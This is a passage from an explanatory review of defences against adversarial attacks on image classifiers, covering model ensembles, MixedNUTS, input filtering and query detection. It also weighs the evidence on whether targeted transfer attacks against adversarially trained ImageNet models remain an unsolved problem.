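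Even if the members of an ensemble have different weaknesses, some of those weaknesses may match the source model's. An attacker who uses several source models may also find a change that fools several members at once. The tests in the table included neither targeted attacks nor attacks made on a copy of the ensemble.

### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines two already trained networks, one adversarially trained and one ordinary, to recover accuracy on unaltered images without further training. Its ImageNet version reached 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the undefended ResNet-50 in the *PubDef* tests, but it has about 15 times as many parameters.

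The method relies on how confident each network is. Suppose the robust network has 60% of the weight and the ordinary one 40%. An attack on the cat photograph makes the ordinary network give truck 99% and cat 1%, while the robust network still gives cat 70% and truck 10%. The mixture gives truck 45.6% and cat 42.4%, so the attack succeeds. *MixedNUTS* therefore transforms the robust network's scores before mixing them, with settings chosen to widen the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers. If this raises the robust network's probability for cat to 95% and lowers truck to 1%, the mixture gives cat 57.4% and truck 40.2%.

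The transformation cannot help when the robust network has low confidence. An attacker can then change the mixture's label by fooling only the ordinary network, which attacks from ordinary source models do well. This would explain why the ImageNet combination resisted transfer attacks less well than Swin-L in the tests by Djilani and colleagues, even though its robust half appears to be the same Swin-L. AutoAttack changed 25.48% of the combination's labels at 4/255, slightly less than the 25.98% for Swin-L. But all ten transfer attacks changed more of the combination's labels (0.58% to 2.65%) than of Swin-L's (0.21% to 1.14%).

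AutoAttack probably gains little from the combination's ordinary network because, with full access, it can already exploit the photographs on which Swin-L is weak. A transfer attacker usually cannot find those weaknesses, so an easily fooled ordinary network helps it more. The relative difference narrows at larger budgets. The momentum attack succeeded almost four times as often against the combination as against Swin-L at 4/255, but less than twice as often at 16/255 (6.23% versus 3.43%).

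A defender may reasonably accept a rise of one or two percentage points in the attack success rate in return for better clean accuracy. AutoAttack was run with access to the whole combination, so its result covers an attacker who knows the defence. Djilani's team did not run targeted attacks. To succeed, a targeted attack would have to make the ordinary half favour the target class strongly enough to outweigh the robust half.

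### Filtering the image first

A filter is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, so a developer can add one to an existing system. Naseer and colleagues tested four filters against targeted attacks. They trained generators on an ordinary ResNet-50, without accounting for the filters, and used them to attack VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 behind each filter.

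Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, was the least effective. A version of JPEG designed for neural networks did somewhat better. The strongest defence at 16/255 was NRP, a separate purifier network meant to restore the original image, but its protection broke down quickly at larger budgets. Near 32/255, the strongest was median blur, which replaces each pixel value with the median of the values in a 5-by-5 square around it.

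Median blur shows why filters work poorly against these generators. If an attacker changes up to 12 of the 25 values in the filter's window by a large amount, the median still lies within the range of the unchanged ones. But if the attacker raises all 25 by 16 levels, the median also rises by 16. The generators produce smooth changes that form broad patterns of the target class, many of which survive the filter.

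Filters can reduce clean accuracy more than light adversarial training does. On the ordinary ResNet-50, JPEG reduced it by 5.33 points, median blur by 14.85 and NRP by 2.94, compared with 4.10 for adversarial training at 1/255.

Unlike adversarial training, a filter depends on secrecy, because an attacker who knows about it can plan for it. Djilani and colleagues cite work on query attacks in which filtering made attacks that ignored it seven times less effective, but attacks designed for the filter overcame it easily. A transfer attacker could also put the filter in front of the source model and look for changes that survive it.

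### Detecting repeated queries

An operator can record recent queries and block users who send many nearly identical images. In their slides on PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues present this as part of a three-layer defence: secret weights block white-box attacks, query detection and randomness block query attacks, and PubDef blocks transfer attacks. Operators can also return only the top label, or distort the scores without changing that label. The distortion can mislead attacks that follow the scores.

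Detectors should catch targeted query attacks more easily than untargeted ones, because targeted attacks need several times as many queries. An attacker who knows about the detector might spread the queries over many accounts or disguise how similar the images are. Sitawarin and colleagues tested added noise but not a detector, and only against untargeted attacks. A detector also gives no protection against an attacker who needs to send only one image, so it can only supplement a defence against transfer attacks.

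## Why do some papers call the problem unsolved and others nearly solved?

Researchers use "unsolved" for both the attacker's problem and the defender's. Some mean that attackers still cannot reliably make a robust model output a chosen class. Others mean that robust models still make mistakes under attack, or that nobody can rule such mistakes out. Both can be true at once, since an attack that works on one image in 100 may be too unreliable for the attacker but still concern the defender. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers run their tests.

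### What researchers call open

In November 2022, Zhao and colleagues wrote that "targeted transferability remains an open problem", and so tested only untargeted attacks. They meant that attackers were struggling, even against undefended models. They called adversarial training "generally effective". They also wrote that transfer on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR has been "well solved", again from the attacker's perspective.

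Djilani and colleagues come closest to calling the problem solved. They conclude that simple adversarial training stops most of the leading black-box attacks and call it a "highly effective baseline defense" for systems accessed through an API, but they tested only untargeted attacks. When they ask for "more targeted attack strategies" at the end, they mean attacks designed for robust models, not attacks with a target class.

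| Source | Date | What remains open | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | Defended models still make too many mistakes | CIFAR-10, mainly white-box attacks |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2022 | Attackers cannot reliably transfer a chosen class | Targeted transfer in general |
| Djilani and colleagues | 2024 | Attackers need better methods against robust models | Untargeted transfer and query attacks on ImageNet |
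| Cox and Bunzel | 2025 | Defenders cannot test every possible attack | Transfer attacks in general |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Attackers need to take on stronger defences and more targeted settings | Transfer attacks on ImageNet |

Wang and colleagues also write that all the targeted attacks in one of their comparisons had limited effect on defences. This is true of adversarial training but not of HGD, another defence they tested, which uses a network to clean the image before it is classified. L2T made a classifier protected by HGD output the target class 86.8% of the time.

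### What the main evaluations cover

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested both transfer and query attacks in 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The table compares the benchmark with three other evaluations.

| Evaluation | Attacks | Attack goals | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 23 transfer | Untargeted | Three adversarially trained networks, three input filters, three purifying networks |
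| Zheng and colleagues | 30 transfer, 29 query | Both | Adversarially trained models, and defences applied when the model is in use |
| Djilani and colleagues | 10 transfer, 4 query | Untargeted | Nine models from RobustBench |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 transfer | Both | One adversarially trained network, three purifying networks, randomised smoothing |

RobustBench ranks defences, whereas BlackboxBench ranks attacks. An attack can top a ranking of attacks while almost never working on a robust model. Zheng and colleagues name the Bayesian Attack as the best targeted transfer attack. It attacks many slightly different versions of the source model, and appears to be the same method as MBA in the 2026 benchmark. In that benchmark, MBA had the best credible targeted result against the adversarially trained network, with a success rate of 0.3%.

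### How the test changes the answer

The rule for counting successes can make a failed attack look fairly effective. Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 photographs that four undefended networks all classified correctly, then counted any wrong label from a defended network as a success. But the defended networks mislabelled many of these photographs before any attack. The table gives the reported untargeted success rates at 16/255 and, in brackets, the percentage points that remain after subtracting those errors.

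| Defence | Errors without attack | PGD | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 22.2% | 22.1% (−0.1) | 26.0% (+3.8) | 62.0% (+39.8) |
| The same with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% (0.0) | 22.6% (+4.0) | 53.4% (+34.8) |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 56.8% | 61.2% (+4.4) | 73.2% (+16.4) | 87.3% (+30.5) |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% (+4.8) | 62.0% (+53.7) | 69.4% (+61.1) |

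CDA trains a generator against an ordinary source model, while RFA, an attack based on the work of Springer and colleagues, uses an adversarially trained one. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. PGD caused no net increase in errors on the first network, although its reported success rate of 22.1% suggests that it fooled the network about one time in five.

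Djilani et al. and Zheng et al. both count label changes instead, which removes most ordinary errors from the total. This choice matters much less for targeted attacks. If a network with a 22.2% error rate spread its errors evenly over 999 wrong classes, it would predict a randomly chosen target class only about 0.02% of the time.

Error rates also don't measure how close an attack came to working, so Zhao and colleagues recorded the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes in each model's output. On the first network in the table, the average rank stayed between 2 and 4 under every attack except RFA, which pushed it down to 30. Several attacks pushed it past 300 on an undefended VGG-19. The attacks from ordinary source models therefore seem to have barely changed the defended network's scores, rather than narrowly failed.

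Papers use "adversarially trained" to describe very different networks. Djilani and colleagues list the experiments behind ten theories of why attacks transfer. Five of the experiments included no defended model, three used networks trained with the single-step fast gradient sign method, and only two used networks trained with PGD. When an attack paper reports high success against "adversarially trained models", those models may be only the early Inception networks, many of which had single-step training.

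Running an attack for too few optimisation steps can make a defence look stronger than it is, but the right number depends on the attack. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks stopped improving within ten steps and sometimes got worse after that, so they ran those attacks for ten steps and most other step-by-step attacks for 50. Targeted attacks need many more steps than that.

The amount of computation in each step also matters. Attacks that transform the image often average the gradient over several random copies, and newer attacks have tended to use more copies. When Zhao and colleagues gave five such attacks the same number of copies, the oldest, which resizes and pads the image, performed best, so some of the apparent progress in attacks came from extra computation.

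Benchmarks usually fix the target class in advance, but a real attacker may have some choice of target. Although CDA is an untargeted attack, it made a classifier label almost every altered photograph "harp". An attacker who wanted that label would have succeeded nearly every time, but almost all of the same images would have failed a test with random target classes.

Finally, the source model may resemble the attacked model more than the term "black-box" suggests. Many developers start from a public pre-trained network, or backbone, and fine-tune it for their own task. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers from 21 families of backbones and compared about 20,000 pairs of source and attacked models with a shared backbone. Their simplest attack uses only the backbone B and looks for the change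 that maximises

1 − cos( B(x + δ), B(x) )

Here B(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes for the image, and cos is cosine similarity. The attacker pushes these features as far as possible from their original direction, without knowing the classifier's labels or how its developer fine-tuned it. The attack did better than a strong query attack and nearly as well as a white-box attack.

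The attack is untargeted, and none of the backbones was adversarially trained. But a company that fine-tunes a public robust model could be exposed in the same way, and tests with unrelated source models would not reveal this. Zheng and colleagues find that adversarial images also transfer better between models trained with the same strategy. They attribute this to the models relying on the same frequencies in the image, meaning equally fine or coarse detail.

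### Which budget is fair

RobustBench and Djilani et al. use a perturbation budget of 4/255, while Zhao et al. and Wang et al. use 16/255. The smaller budget is suitable for testing whether a defence does what its developers claim.

An attacker, however, has no reason to respect the developer's limit on perturbation size. If no person looks at the images, even obvious changes may go unnoticed. A defence may also work only against small perturbations. Djilani and colleagues describe an early study by Papernot and colleagues in which training with small perturbations produced gradient masking, and a black-box attacker overcame it by doubling the perturbation budget.

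Even at one L-infinity budget, attacks can differ a lot in how much they change the image. Zhao and colleagues report each attack's peak signal-to-noise ratio. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and r as the root mean square change, this is

PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(r)

PGD's average of 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of about 10 levels out of 255, RFA's 24.5 to about 15, and CDA's 24.2 to almost 16, so CDA changed nearly every pixel value by the full budget. Larger changes may explain part of RFA's success, but they cannot explain most of it, because the momentum attack also made changes of nearly 15 levels and added only 0.4 points to the first network's error rate.

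No single perturbation budget is a fair test for every purpose. Results at 4/255 show whether the training worked, while results at 16/255 are more relevant to an operator who might not notice larger changes. Plotting attack success against budget would serve both purposes and also show whether an attack that fails at one limit starts to work just beyond it.

### The case that the defence nearly works

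The optimistic case starts from the low success rate of targeted transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues tested 25 targeted attacks at 16/255, and 24 of them produced the target class on the adversarially trained network at most 0.3% of the time. The exception is OPS, whose figure is doubtful. The main objection is that these tests used ordinary source models. Springer and colleagues had much more success with robust source models at the same budget, though against older defences. The low rates therefore show only that targeted attacks from mismatched source models fail.

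Optimists can also argue that better white-box robustness makes black-box attacks even harder. Djilani and colleagues found a link between white-box and black-box robustness, and suggest that the first could stand in for the second. But the link did not hold among their four best models, and the evidence for it comes only from untargeted attacks.

White-box robustness is a useful guide only if the white-box attacks were strong enough. DiffPure, which isn't a form of adversarial training, shows why. Its developers claimed leading white-box robustness, yet CDA and RFA each added more than 50 percentage points to its error rate. Zhao and colleagues say DiffPure gives "a false sense of security". A better white-box test might have revealed the weakness.

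A further argument for optimism is that attackers can't tell in advance which images will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given image would fool an unseen model. That helps a defender if each failure is costly to the attacker, as it would be for an impostor at a passport gate. It helps much less if attempts are cheap. If every altered photograph had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker who submitted 500 would have a 78% chance of at least one success:

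1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one image for a given target class will probably resist similar ones. The true chance could therefore be much lower, but a low success rate per image is not enough to make a system safe.

### The case that the problem is still open

Sceptics reply that the tests used the wrong source models. RFA added 39.8 points of error on the L-infinity network in the table above, and none of the other 22 attacks added more than 3.8. If Zhao and colleagues had left out RFA, the defence would have looked almost perfect.

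The source model may not even need adversarial training. DRA, an attack in the 2026 benchmark, fine-tunes the source model so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. In Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests, the adversarially trained network mislabeled 70.8% of DRA's images, compared with about 40% for the weakest attacks.

Both results come from untargeted attacks at 16/255. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found that robust source models raised untargeted success by only about six points on average. DRA's lead would probably shrink too, since Zheng and colleagues list it among the attacks that generally need a large perturbation budget to stay effective. The objection about source models is therefore much stronger at 16/255 than at 4/255.

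The sceptics are right that hardly anyone has tested targeted attacks on the strongest defences. The 2026 benchmark leaves DRA out of its targeted tests, although DRA was the best untargeted attack on the adversarially trained network. Optimists can answer only by extrapolating from other attacks. The untargeted version of L2T caused errors on almost half the images, but the targeted version produced the target class on only 0.2%, and optimists can expect a similar drop for DRA. That is a reasonable guess, but DRA changes the source model and L2T does not, so DRA's success rate might fall less.

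Sceptics also point out that low success today doesn't logically limit the success of future attacks. Djilani and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. Evaluators can only report how a model did against the attacks they tried. For Swin-L at 4/255, white-box tests are consistent with targeted success of up to about 40%, while the ten transfer attacks from an ordinary source model each changed at most about 1% of labels. The two sides disagree about how much of this gap future attackers could close.

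Targeted attacks on undefended networks have become far more successful since 2016, but the same improvements have hardly helped against adversarial training, which gives optimists some support. However, researchers still develop most new black-box attacks on weakly defended models, as Djilani and colleagues complain, so the lack of progress may be due as much to a lack of effort as to the strength of the defence. A sustained attempt to build targeted attacks for robust models would test the defence much better than another benchmark of attacks built for ordinary ones.

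### Can testing put a limit on the risk?

In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel proposed a four-step method for estimating transfer risk, partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require companies to show that their systems are secure.

1. The tester measures how similar the model is to a range of possible source models, using centred kernel alignment.
2. The tester picks at least one source model with a score above an upper threshold and at least one below a lower threshold. There should be more than two in total, and preferably five or more.
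3. The tester makes attacks on each source model and records how often they fool the model under test.
4. A regression, a statistical fit to these results, gives an estimate of the overall risk.

Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 and 0.35. They also report that most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, with a median of about 0.45, so most candidates would probably fall between the thresholds and belong to neither group. They don't specify which variables or data the regression should use. A line fitted to five source models would also provide little information about a sixth trained differently.

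Even a working version would produce an estimate rather than a limit. Statistics can limit the success rate of one fixed attack. If it fails on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the highest success rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.3%. This limit holds only for that attack, with the same source model, budget and way of choosing target classes. Testing more images would lower it but would reveal nothing about a different attack. Sampling source models at random wouldn't solve the problem either, because attackers look for the source model that works best.

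Cox and Bunzel largely accept this. They doubt that testing can achieve "full or even adequate coverage", so they aim to cover more of the possible attacks and make attacks harder. One of their arguments is weak because it relies on a result about training a simple classifier on data with outliers, not about attacking a trained network. Their conclusion still holds, because a true limit would have to cover every change within the budget. Formal guarantees like Hein and Andriushchenko's do this, but tests with a few source models cannot.

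The proposal could be more useful for choosing between models. If a company tests two candidates with attacks built on the same varied set of source models and one fails far more often, that one is probably the riskier choice, even though neither failure rate is an upper limit.
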